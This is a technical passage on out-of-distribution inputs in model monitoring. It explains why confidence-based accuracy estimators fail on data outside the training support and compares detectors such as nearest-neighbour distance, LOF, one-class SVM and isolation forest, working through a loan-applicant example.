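### How the notion differs from drift, outliers, novelty and attacks

Drift is a change in a whole population. In the income example, the mix of applicants drifted, but every applicant stayed inside the support. If just one applicant in 10,000 falls outside the support, a drift statistic barely changes.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish several other terms that people use loosely. An outlier differs markedly from the other members of a given dataset. A 41-year-old might be an outlier among the lender's training applicants, but she is inside the support because the training distribution produced her. If a production window is full of 25-year-olds, they are all outside the support even though none is an outlier in that window. Novelty detection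 means looking for inputs that belong to none of the training categories, usually so that developers can learn from them.

Most research on OOD detection is about new classes, or semantic shift. If someone uploads a selfie to a food classifier, none of its classes is correct, and Yang and colleagues say the model should make no prediction. Its accuracy on selfies is zero whatever its confidence. But a 25-year-old loan applicant will either repay or default, so a correct answer exists and the lender's model may give it. The model's accuracy on young applicants is unknown, and the lender would like to estimate it.

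Yang and colleagues count a change of image style as covariate shift, under which developers usually expect a model to keep working. They call flagging such inputs controversial, except in high-risk uses such as medical imaging. Performance estimation gives another reason to flag them, because even if the model keeps working, its confidence on them is untested.

Adversarial inputs are inputs altered to make the model err. The survey classifies these as covariate shift too, but they can lie well inside the support. For example, a 44-year-old applicant who gives her age as 46 changes the model's prediction from default to repayment, even though 46 is an ordinary age for this lender's applicants.

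### Five hard cases

An input can fall within the observed range and still lie outside the training support. If the lender had applicants aged 40 to 50 and 60 to 70 but none in between, a 55-year-old would be outside the support, though a check on the minimum and maximum would pass her. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, argue that inputs in large gaps must count as unlike the training data, and that interpolation and extrapolation are the ends of a continuum. Measured performance can change a lot along that continuum. They cite a global map of nematode abundance whose R², the share of variation explained, was 0.46 when the test points were a random sample and 0.19 when they were spatially separated from the training points.

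An input can lie outside the training support even when each of its values is ordinary, if the training data lacks that combination. An age of 42 is ordinary for an applicant, and so is 30 years in the same job, but an applicant with both is probably outside the support. A monitor that checks one variable at a time will miss this. Meyer and Pebesma point out that such combinations are hard even for experts to spot.

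A new category code is outside the support by definition if it has probability zero in the reference distribution. The change may still be trivial, for example if a software update has renamed "self-employed". The result also depends on whether the monitor checks the raw record or the model's input. If the software converts every unknown code to "other" before the model receives it, the raw record is outside the support but the model's input may be inside.

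If a classifier of cats and dogs is trained on indoor photographs and then receives outdoor ones, the raw images are outside the support, but the correct labels don't depend on the background. Whether the change is harmless depends on what the model learned. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine training images whose top-left pixel is always red. A network could fit these images perfectly by learning to tell cats from dogs, or by learning a rule that gives the same answers when that pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is yellow.

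An input can fall outside its training range without affecting the model's predictions. Application numbers only go up, so every production record has a higher one than any reference record, and a monitor that included them would flag every production record. Meyer and Pebesma avoid this by weighting each input by its importance in the model, so inputs that the model ignores have no effect. Aaronson and colleagues show that this is not enough. Their guarantee requires the training and production data to match both on the inputs that the model uses and on those that the true answer depends on. If the lender's model ignored age but repayment depended on it, a monitor weighted by importance would pass the young applicants, and the performance estimate could still be wrong.

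### Many inputs

The convex hull is a natural way to define "among the data". It is the smallest convex region that contains every sample point, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) show that new points almost never fall inside the hull when there are many input variables. They cite a theorem that if points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall in the hull of N earlier ones only if N exceeds about 2^(d/2) / d. With 100 input variables, N would have to exceed about 11 trillion.

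Most test images can fall outside the hull of the training images even when the images are represented by a network's learned features instead of raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested random subsets of the 512 features that a trained network computes for ImageNet photographs. With 10 features, 90% of the test images were inside the hull, but only 26% were with 20 features and 1% with 30.

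This does not mean that the test images were outside the support, since they were ordinary images for that dataset and networks classify such images well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise. It is also a poor guide to the support. If data lie on a circle, every new point is outside the hull of the earlier ones, an effect that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also illustrates in two dimensions. The centre soon falls inside the hull, though no data occur there.

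Using balls around the sample points has the same problem, because the balls must be large. For ten inputs, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula for the minimum radius gives 1.2 with 1,000 records, which is more than the full range of any input. With a million records, the radius is still 0.64.

Strict overlap also becomes harder to satisfy. D'Amour and colleagues prove a limit on how far the averages of two populations can differ under it. For p independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and equal numbers of records from the two populations, it is

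average difference in means ≤ √(1 / (η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

With η = 0.05, the reference and production means of a single input can differ by up to 4.1 standard deviations. The average difference can be at most 0.41 standard deviations across 100 inputs and 0.04 across 10,000. Small shifts in many inputs therefore add up to a large one, although the limit is looser when the inputs are strongly correlated. Discarding the records without overlap may leave very few. If the best possible classifier can tell reference from production records with 99% accuracy, at most 20% of the pooled records have an h(x) between 0.05 and 0.95.

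The usual reply is that not every input matters. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the difference between the populations depends only on a few inputs, overlap in those few is enough. When only the age mix of applicants has changed, the density ratio depends on age alone, however many other inputs there are. Overlap in a summary of the inputs can also be enough, provided the outcome depends on nothing else. The theorem by Aaronson and colleagues has a similar form. If the truth and the model each use at most k of n inputs, the number of training examples needed grows roughly as

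(v + k log n) / error

where v measures how flexible the rules are. The total number of inputs enters only through its logarithm, and production data may differ arbitrarily on the unused ones. They extend the result to rules that use a few weighted combinations of inputs, which is closer to what a neural network learns.

All of these results require knowing which inputs or combinations matter, and if an input never varied in the data, the data cannot show whether that input matters. The lender has no labels for anyone under 40, so it cannot learn from its own records whether being 25 makes a difference.

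## Why confidence fails where there was no training data

CBPE averages the loan model's score for a 25-year-old with all the others, even though no labels were available to check it. This score is unreliable partly because no method can determine a model's accuracy on such applicants without labels, and partly because common models extrapolate in ways that often make their scores too high.

### Two worlds with the same data

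Two worlds can have exactly the same training records, reference records, unlabelled production inputs and fitted model, but different repayment rates among young applicants. In world A, repayment follows the lender's fitted curve down to age 20, so about 5% of 25-year-olds would repay. In world B, it follows the curve from age 40 to 70, but 70% of applicants aged 20 to 30 would repay.

A label-free method has no other information, so it returns the same estimate in both worlds. The model rejects all the young applicants, which makes it about 95% accurate on them in world A and 30% accurate in world B. An estimate of 95% would be 65 points too high in world B. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 62.5%, is off by 32.5 points in either world.

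Assuming covariate shift does not determine the accuracy here. The assumption was false in the recession example, but both worlds satisfy it because at age 25 there is no reference value of p(y|x) for production to match. Białek and colleagues cite impossibility theorems that Ben-David and others published in 2010 for the general point that nobody can estimate performance without labels unless they assume something about the shift. Outside the reference support, that assumption must be about p(y|x) itself.

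If a share q of production inputs lies outside the training support, the model's accuracy on them could be anything from 0 to 1, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere in a range of width q. The worst-case error of any single estimate is therefore at least q/2.

The lender can narrow the range by assuming more. Its fitted curve never rises by more than 3.75 percentage points per year of age. If the true repayment rate is 32% at age 40 and changes by at most 3.75 points per year below that age, the model's accuracy must be between 60% and 75% on 38-year-olds, but it can be anything from 12% to 100% on 25-year-olds. The assumption is useful just outside the support but barely narrows the range 15 years away from it, and no reference record can test whether the assumption holds.

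### Weights with no records to carry them

PAPE and importance weighting both rely on the density ratio w(x). Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, give the identity behind weighted calibration. If "loss" is the quantity that a calibrator minimises when somebody fits it, then

E_prod[loss(x, y)] = E_ref[w(x) × loss(x, y)]

The proof multiplies and divides by p_ref(x), so p_ref(x) must be positive wherever p_prod(x) is. Otherwise the right-hand side leaves out the loss on every production input outside the reference support.

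PAPE may give no error message when this happens, because it computes weights only for reference records. Suppose 10% of the lender's production applicants are aged 20 to 30, and the other 90% have the same age mix as the reference data. Every reference applicant then gets a weight of 0.9, however well PAPE's classifier detects the young applicants. Since all the weights are equal, PAPE fits the same calibrator as CBPE.

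The average weight over the reference data is the one remaining sign that some production inputs fall outside the reference support. With exact weights, it equals the share of production inputs inside the support, which here is 0.9 instead of 1. Estimated weights are rarely accurate enough to rely on this sign, and the common practice of rescaling them to average 1 removes it.

Pampari and Ermon propose computing the density ratio on a network's internal features, after training the network to make those features look alike in both datasets. This can create overlap where the raw inputs have none, but it helps only if inputs with the same features also have the same chance of each label. For example, if the lender's confidence score were the only feature, 25-year-olds would overlap perfectly with 65-year-olds because both groups score 0.95, even though the younger group may repay at a different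 rate.

### Calibration is an average over the people in the data

A calibration check uses only reference records, so a group with zero probability in the reference distribution has no effect on the result. If the reference distribution contains no 25-year-olds, for example, a model can be perfectly calibrated on the reference data and still be wrong about every 25-year-old.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive the exact condition for calibration to survive a covariate shift. For the confidence of the predicted class, it is that at every confidence level s

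E_prod[P(correct | x) | s] = E_ref[P(correct | x) | s]

Production inputs with a given confidence must have the same average chance of a correct prediction as reference inputs with that confidence. The distribution of inputs can otherwise change freely. In one example, the inputs follow a bell curve whose centre moves from −0.5 to 0.5, while the model's score and the true probability are both symmetric around zero. Inputs of −1 and 1 both get a score of 0.75 and both have a true probability of 0.5, so the model is miscalibrated by 0.25 at that score both before and after the shift.

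The lender's reference applicants with a confidence of 0.95 are all about 65 years old, and the model is correct for 95% of them. Suppose that half of the production applicants with that confidence are 25 years old. The model is then correct for 95% of the whole group in world A but only 62.5% in world B. Whether the condition holds depends on labels the lender doesn't have.

Dong and colleagues turn their condition into a training objective that does not use density ratios, so unbounded ratios cannot destabilise it. The objective still requires a value of p(y|x) for each production input, which they get from an extra output layer fitted to the labelled source data. For a 25-year-old, that layer's output would also be an extrapolation.

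Calibration that fails to carry over can also leave scores too low. Pampari and Ermon simulated two populations with the same p(y|x) but differently shaped input distributions, and calibrated a network on the first. Among inputs with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, 70–80% were positive in the first population and nearly 100% in the second. For the second population, the calibrated scores were worse than the uncalibrated ones.

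### What models return instead

The loan model's confidence is sigmoid(0.15 × |age − 45|). It depends only on how far an age is from 45, where the prediction changes, and not on how far it is from the training data. So 25-year-olds score the same as 65-year-olds, and confidence keeps rising at younger ages.

Decision trees extrapolate differently. A tree splits the age range at thresholds between training values and stores one repayment rate for each interval, or leaf. The lowest leaf has no lower limit. If the lowest split is at age 43, every younger applicant gets the repayment rate of the training applicants aged 40 to 43, about 37%. The tree would predict default for a 25-year-old with a confidence of 63%, the same as for a 41-year-old. Random forests and boosted trees such as XGBoost combine many trees, so their output and confidence also stay constant beyond the outermost splits, no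 matter how far the input is from the training data.

The calibrator inside CBPE or PAPE also extrapolates. The model gives 25-year-olds a repayment probability of 0.05, but no reference applicant scores below 0.32. A calibrator that fits a logistic curve would extend the curve and leave 0.05 roughly unchanged. Białek and colleagues used boosted trees, which would put the young applicants in the lowest leaf and assign them about 0.37. The estimated accuracy on this group would be about 95% with the first calibrator and 63% with the second, although both fit the reference data equally well.

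Neural networks have received the most theoretical attention. Most of the results concern ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, t), that is, zero for negative values and the value itself for positive ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the confidence of such a network tends to 100% along almost every ray from the origin. The proof idea is short:

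1. Because each unit is made of two straight pieces, the network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions. Within a region, the score of class k is a linear function, v_k·x + a_k.
2. Take an input x and move outwards along the ray αx by increasing α. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, and there are only finitely many regions. From some point on, the ray therefore stays in a single region.
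3. In that region the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k. The gap between two classes grows in proportion to α, unless their slopes v_k·x happen to be equal.
4. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. As the gaps grow, the class with the steepest slope gets a probability that tends to 1.

"Almost every" excludes rays with tied slopes, which are a negligible share of all rays as long as no two classes have identical vectors v_k in the same region. Hein and colleagues consider identical vectors hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

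Suppose the gap between two classes' scores in the outermost region is 1 + 0.8α. Confidence is 86% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5. Temperature scaling, a standard way to calibrate networks, divides all scores by a constant. With a constant of 2, confidence is 92% at α = 5 and 98.9% at α = 10, so scaling only delays the rise.

The theorem describes a limit, so confidence can fall for a while before it becomes extreme, and the theorem does not give the distance at which that happens. It does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, or to ages, which are also bounded. Incomes and loan amounts come closer to meeting its assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the result to cases where only one input becomes extreme, as a misplaced decimal point might cause. The extension requires every class's score to depend on that input in the outermost region,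 and for confidence to reach 100%, no two classes' scores may depend on it equally. The argument does not cover categories such as occupation codes, which cannot move towards infinity.

Not every model stays confident far from its training data. Radial basis function networks compute their scores from the input's similarity to stored training points, which falls with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that far from all the training points, such a network gives every class nearly the same probability, about 50% each when there are two. They also trained ordinary networks on batches in which half of the images were noise, with a penalty for high confidence on the noise. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, but developers must specify in advance what inputs outside the support look like.

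### What ensembles and Bayesian methods repair

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, and users treat disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty. This helps when the models extrapolate differently. But if each network's prediction approaches a fixed value as an input moves farther from the training data, the average and the disagreement must do so too. Ulmer and Cinà prove this for four common measures of uncertainty, including the ensemble's average confidence and the variance between its members.

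If four of an ensemble's five networks become certain of default as an input moves away from the training data, and the fifth becomes certain of repayment, the ensemble's confidence settles at 80%. If all five become certain of default, it settles at 100%. On a synthetic dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty for an ordinary ensemble. The effect was weaker for an anchored ensemble, whose members are more diverse because training keeps each one close to its own random starting point.

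A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and its prediction averages over that distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse the two-class case with a normal distribution over the weights. The confidence is then approximately sigmoid(|z(x)|), where

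z(x) = f(x) / √(1 + (π/8) v(x))

Here f(x) is the ordinary network's log-odds and v(x) is their variance. Far from the data, f(x) grows in proportion to the distance and v(x) in proportion to its square. The numerator and denominator therefore grow at the same rate, and the confidence tends to a limit below 100%. The recommended method, the Laplace approximation, leaves the predicted classes unchanged, and a normal distribution over the last layer's weights alone is enough to produce this limit.

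A limit below 100% can still be very high. Suppose the lender treats the slope of its curve as uncertain, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and keeps the boundary at 45. For a 25-year-old, f = −3 and v = 20² × 0.05² = 1, so z is about −2.5 and the confidence falls from 95% to 93%. As the distance from the boundary grows, the confidence approaches 99%. With thousands of training records, the standard deviation might be closer to 0.01, and the confidence for a 25-year-old would stay at 95%. A wider distribution for the slope lowers the confidence further, but it also makes the model underconfident on familiar inputs.

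Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) address the remaining overconfidence in a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They add infinitely many ReLU features to the network, which makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, so the confidence tends to 50%.

That repairs the overconfidence far from the data, but it does not produce an accuracy estimate. If CBPE used a confidence of 50% for the young applicants, its estimate would be 45 points too low in world A and 20 points too high in world B. The lender's Bayesian average also covers only logistic curves. Fitting world B requires a curve that falls as age decreases to 40 and rises again below 40, and no choice of slope gives a logistic curve that shape.

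### How large the error is

Let q be the share of production inputs outside the reference support. Write C_in and C_out for the average confidence inside and outside it, and A_in and A_out for the accuracy. The estimate and the true accuracy are

estimate = (1 − q) C_in + q C_out

truth = (1 − q) A_in + q A_out

If the scores are calibrated inside the support, C_in = A_in, and subtracting leaves

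estimate − truth = q (C_out − A_out)

Suppose 10% of the inputs lie outside the training support, where the model's average confidence is 0.95 but its accuracy is 0.55. Inside the support, both figures are 0.90. The confidence-based estimate of accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905, while the true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.865. The estimate is higher than the 0.90 accuracy that the developers measured on the reference data, even though the true accuracy has fallen.

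CBPE's confidence interval does not reflect this error. For 2,000 predictions, with a score of 0.90 for inputs inside the training support and 0.95 for those outside it, the 95% interval runs from about 0.892 to 0.918 and excludes the true value. A larger window would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

High confidence also leaves more room to overestimate performance than to underestimate it. A_out can be anything from 0 to 1, so the estimate in this example can be up to 9.5 points too high but at most half a point too low.

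Other estimators give different answers because each one implicitly assigns its own accuracy to inputs outside the support. The table assumes that production inputs inside the support are distributed like the reference data, that the weights are exact, and that the ATC threshold is below 0.95.

| Method | Accuracy implied outside | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, CBPE, PAPE | 0.95 | 0.905 |
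| ATC | 1.00 | 0.910 |
| Importance weighting, weights rescaled to average 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Importance weighting, weights as they are | 0.00 | 0.810 |
| Truth in this example | 0.55 | 0.865 |

None of the implied figures comes from labelled records of such inputs. The CBPE and PAPE rows also assume that the calibrator doesn't change the scores, but a tree-based calibrator might.

### CBPE on the TableShift datasets

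Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight datasets from TableShift, each with one test set that resembles the training data and a shifted test set that does not. They trained an XGBoost model for each dataset and drew 1,000 windows of 500 predictions from each test set. All figures below are percentages or percentage points, and the last two columns refer to the shifted test set.

| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, shifted data | Calibration error | Error of the CBPE estimate |
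|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 94.2 | 58.6 | 31.9 | 31.6 |
| Hypertension | 67.0 | 60.4 | 14.8 | 6.21 |
| Diabetes | 87.7 | 83.3 | 3.87 | 3.63 |
| Hospital Readmission | 66.6 | 62.5 | 4.05 | 1.94 |
| Income | 83.1 | 81.3 | 5.71 | 1.69 |
| Food Stamps | 84.9 | 82.6 | 1.96 | 1.60 |
| Unemployment | 97.3 | 96.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| College Scorecard | 95.7 | 87.9 | 3.52 | 0.05 |

The model for ASSISTments, a dataset from an online tutoring platform, lost more than a third of its accuracy, and CBPE missed nearly all of the drop. The model for College Scorecard, which describes American colleges, had the second-largest drop, but CBPE's estimate was almost exactly right.

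The paper calls the last column a mean absolute error, but it appears to be a signed average, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. Errors in single windows varied by about a point either way, so the mean absolute error could hardly be 0.05. Errors must also have partly cancelled between scores. The College Scorecard model had a calibration error of 3.5 points, and CBPE's estimate of its precision was off by 2.8.

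The experiment does not show that inputs the model had never seen caused the ASSISTments result. Kivimäki and colleagues say that the types of shift in TableShift are unspecified or unknown. The benchmark's creators tried to measure covariate shift and concept shift separately, but their two measures rise and fall almost together, which suggests that both capture the same thing.

The published figures for ASSISTments rule out label shift alone as the explanation. The share of positive labels fell from 69.5% to 43.7%, but under pure label shift the model would wrongly predict "positive" for the same share of negative cases as before. That share, calculated from the precision and recall, rose from about 16% to 73%. Concept shift, unfamiliar inputs or poor calibration on familiar inputs could explain the rise. If unfamiliar inputs were the whole cause, the error formula implies that they made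 up at least 32% of the data, because C_out − A_out cannot exceed 1.

### Evidence on inputs that were new to the model

Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, plotted the internal features of a network that classifies tissue slides. The shifted data were slides prepared with a different staining protocol. One region of the plot contained many shifted images but few from the unshifted validation set, and an extremely high proportion of the predictions there were wrong. They present this as an illustration, based on a two-dimensional projection of one network's features. It is consistent with their observation that confidence-based estimators tend to overestimate accuracy under natural shifts.

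The most detailed study on tabular data is *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020), which trained models on 588 features from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The data came from two American databases: MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at one Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at many hospitals.

In one experiment, researchers picked a feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this with 100 different features. Most models became more certain as the values became absurd, when they should have become less certain. The theory for ReLU networks predicts this, and *Know Your Limits*, which appeared a month later, supplied the proof. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark of medical tables, reports that some detectors do worse than random when they rely on a trained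 model's outputs, and attributes this to the same overconfidence.

Two Bayesian or ensemble methods did not follow the trend, but they predicted deaths less well than the others. The anchored ensemble was slightly worse. Bayes by Backprop reached an AUROC of only 0.63 for mortality on MIMIC-III, compared with about 0.85 for most models. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its apparent caution came from fitting the data poorly.

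They also removed groups of patients from the training data and brought them back for testing. Newborns were an exception, but the models were about as certain about most groups as about familiar patients. For emergency and urgent admissions, the AUROC for mortality was 0.71 to 0.74, well below that for patients in general. A hospital that had never treated such patients would have received worse predictions without any drop in confidence.

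A model can still work on inputs far from its training data. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted the patients from MIMIC-III and eICU together, the two sets were almost completely disjoint. Yet models trained on one database predicted deaths in the other nearly as well as in their own, as measured by AUROC, presumably because the features that separated the databases mattered little for survival. However, AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and a model can rank them correctly while all its probabilities are too high. The result therefore doesn't show whether C_out − A_out was small, and a hospital could not have known in advance that the ranking would hold.

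## Detecting unsupported inputs from the input values themselves

A monitor that looks only at the input columns cannot inherit the model's overconfidence, because it never uses the model's output. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed such a monitor for neural networks in industrial use. He regarded inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important potential source of errors, and he tested a measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. The rule is to estimate the density p(x) of the training inputs and flag an input when

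log p(x) < threshold

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) cautions that this early success may have depended on the data having only 16 dimensions. Densities become much harder to estimate as the number of dimensions grows, and most of the methods below use something simpler instead.

### Range, type and category checks

The simplest monitor stores each column's data type and either its range or its list of categories in the reference data. It flags any record that has a value that doesn't match. Building the monitor takes one pass through the reference data, checking a record takes a few comparisons per column, and the operator can immediately see which column caused a flag.

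This is enough for the first lender. The reference ages run from 40 to 70, so the monitor flags every applicant aged 20 to 30. It would also flag a new occupation code or an income entered as text.

Checking each column against its observed range will also flag some ordinary records. If a new record comes from the same distribution as n reference records, its value in a continuous column is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls outside the observed range with probability 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 reference records, this is 0.2% per column, but with 50 independent columns, about 9.5% of ordinary records fall outside the range in at least one. With 10,000 reference records, that share drops to about 1%.

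A typing error in the reference data can make the accepted range too wide. If a 44-year-old is recorded as aged 4, the range starts at 4 and every young applicant passes. Setting the limits at the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles prevents this but also flags more ordinary records.

The main weakness of checking each column separately is that it misses unsupported combinations of values, such as the earlier example of a 42-year-old with 30 years in the same job. She would have started at 12, but she passes even if nobody in the reference data started their current job before 18, because neither value is unusual on its own. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2023) calls such a case a multivariate anomaly, whereas a univariate anomaly is visible in a single column.

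Listing the combinations of values in the reference data works only for combinations of a few columns. With 10,000 reference records and ten independent columns, each with ten equally common categories, a given pair of values from two columns appears about 100 times. A given set of four values from four columns appears once on average, and about 37% of the possible sets never appear. Each new record contains 210 such sets, so a monitor that flagged any unseen set would flag nearly every record.

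### Distance to the nearest reference records

A nearest-neighbour monitor scores a production input by its distance to the k-th closest stored reference record. Some versions average the k smallest distances instead. The threshold should be set using reference records that the monitor has not stored, because a stored record is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero.

A 25-year-old is at least 15 years from every reference applicant, while most applicants in their late fifties have several neighbours within about a month. The method also detects the impossible job history, (42, 30). With both columns measured in years, the nearest combination that respects the age limit of 18 is 4.2 years away. If 1,000 reference applicants were spread evenly over the possible combinations, a typical applicant's fifth-nearest neighbour would be about 1.3 years away.

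With k = 1 and a threshold of ε, this method accepts inputs in the union of balls described in the discussion of support. Devroye and Wise (1980) proposed that estimator for this kind of monitoring in *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*. However, with k = 1, a single erroneous reference record lets through every input within ε of it, while with k = 5 it takes five such records close together.

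The distance is also a rough density estimate. If r is the distance to the k-th neighbour among n records with d columns, and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1, then

p(x) ≈ k / (n ω r^d)

so a large distance means a low density, as in Bishop's rule. The union of balls has a similar link to density estimation: *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) notes that it equals the support of a kernel density estimate whose kernel is a ball.

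According to *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021), the union of balls converges in probability to the true support if the radius shrinks to zero more slowly than n^(−1/d). *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) cites a rate of (log n / n)^(1/d) for the largest gap between the estimated and the true set. At that rate, halving the gap takes a little more than twice the data with one column and over 1,000 times the data with ten.

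Scoring one input against 10,000 records with 20 columns takes 200,000 subtractions, which is trivial for a computer. Computing time matters more when scoring a whole dataset against itself, where it grows with the square of the number of records, n, or with n log n at best.

### Scaling and irrelevant columns

Distances depend on units. If income is in euros and age in years, a €1,000 difference in income outweighs any possible difference in age, so age has almost no effect on the distance. Bouman and colleagues subtract each column's median and divide by its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values, because extreme values affect these less than the mean and standard deviation. A yes/no column in which 90% of the answers are "no" needs a different scale, because its interquartile range is zero and can't be used as a divisor.

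Rescaling gives every column equal weight in the distance, including columns unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the reference ages have a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 6, and the lender adds 100 irrelevant columns, each independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two ordinary applicants is then about 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 28. A 25-year-old is 5.5 standard deviations younger than the average applicant, which adds about 29 to her squared distance from the others. With 1,000 irrelevant columns, the standard deviation of the squared distance rises to 89, so the 29 added by her age is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

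The lender can drop columns or weight them by their importance in the model, as Meyer and Pebesma do, but a column the model ignores may still affect repayment. A range check on age is not affected by the number of other columns, so it is worth keeping alongside a distance-based monitor.

### Local outlier factor

A single distance threshold treats dense and sparse groups alike. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares an input's density with that of its neighbours. For an input a and a reference record b, define

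reach(a, b) = max(distance from b to its own k-th neighbour, distance from a to b)

The density of a is 1 divided by the average reach from a to its k nearest neighbours. Then

LOF(a) = average density of a's neighbours / density of a

A value near 1 means that a is about as crowded as its surroundings.

Suppose salaried applicants have incomes about €100 apart and self-employed applicants have incomes about €2,000 apart. A production applicant whose income is €1,000 from those of her nearest neighbours, all salaried, scores about 10. Another whose income is €2,000 from those of his nearest neighbours, all self-employed, scores about 1, although a nearest-neighbour monitor would rank him as the more unusual of the two.

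Whether that is an advantage depends on what the flag is for. LOF can flag someone in a small gap inside a dense group, where the model had many similar examples. It also has trouble with duplicates, because if an input's neighbours are all identical records, their density is infinite. Duplicates are common in tables with few distinct values. When Bouman and colleagues removed them from a dataset about donors, about 35,000 of some 619,000 records were left.

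LOF takes about as much computation as nearest neighbours, because it needs the same distances plus a stored density for each reference record. Both methods must look for neighbours only among reference records. If the lender fitted them to a production window full of 25-year-olds, the young applicants would be one another's neighbours and none of them would be flagged.

### One-class support vector machines

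A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the reference data. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, set out to find a simple region such that a new point from the same distribution falls outside it with a probability chosen in advance. With the usual kernel, the boundary comes from the function

f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

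where the sum runs over the reference records xᵢ. The monitor flags x when f(x) is negative, that is, when x is not similar enough to the records that carry weight. The fitting procedure chooses the weights αᵢ and the cutoff ρ, and most of the weights usually come out as zero.

The first of the two numbers the user sets, ν, is an upper limit on the share of fitted records outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share with non-zero weights. With ν = 0.05 and 10,000 records, at most 500 lie outside and at least 500 have non-zero weights. The region therefore leaves out some rare but supported inputs, so it is closer to a level set of the density than to the support. If ν = 1, every record gets the same weight and f is a kernel density estimate, up to a constant factor and the cutoff, so the method reduces to Bishop's rule.

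The second number, γ, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If γ is very large, the region shrinks to small areas around individual records, and the monitor flags ordinary new records. A very small γ makes the region close to a ball around a weighted average of the data, so it covers any gap in the middle, such as the gap between ages 50 and 60 in the earlier example.

With a well-chosen γ, the method can catch unseen combinations, but it is as sensitive to scaling and irrelevant columns as any other distance-based method. Scoring in production takes little compute because it uses only the records with non-zero weights. Fitting takes a lot of compute, which typically grows at least with the square of the number of records.

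### Isolation forest

An isolation forest uses no distances. It builds each of its trees, often 100 or more, from a small random sample of the reference data, for example 256 records:

1. Pick a column at random.
2. Pick a random split point between the smallest and largest values of that column among the records in hand.
3. Repeat on both sides until every record is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

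Unusual records tend to end up alone after few splits. If h(x) is the average number of splits on the way to x, and c is the average for a tree of that size (10.2 for 256 records), the score is

S(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)

An input with an average path scores 0.5, and one that is alone after four splits scores 0.76.

The method needs no scaling, and scoring an input with 100 trees takes about a thousand comparisons, however many reference records there are. But its trees extrapolate like the decision trees in the previous section, so in every tree a 20-year-old follows the same path as the youngest reference applicant. With evenly spaced ages and fully grown trees, that path averages 6.1 splits and gives a score of 0.66, whether the new applicant is 39 or 20. Any threshold that flags the 20-year-old therefore also flags the youngest reference applicant.

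Irrelevant columns weaken the method too. If there are 100 columns, a path of ten random splits has a 90% chance of never using age. Unseen combinations are also hard to detect, because a tree must split on both age and years in the job along the same path to separate the 42-year-old with 30 years in her job. The extended isolation forest addresses this by splitting along sloping lines that involve several columns at once.

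### How the methods compare on tabular data

Bouman and colleagues ran 32 detectors on 52 real tabular datasets with known anomalies and left out three datasets on which almost every detector failed. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on 2,446 datasets, of which 800 were synthetic. The first column of figures gives the mean AUROC (higher is better), and the second gives the average rank by area under the precision-recall curve (lower is better).

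| Method | AUROC, Bouman and colleagues | Rank of 14, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to k-th neighbour | 0.769 | 6.68 |
| Isolation forest | 0.764 | 9.56 |
| One-class SVM | 0.723 | 8.15 |
| Gaussian mixture (single model / ensemble) | 0.683 | 4.88 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.630 | 6.20 |

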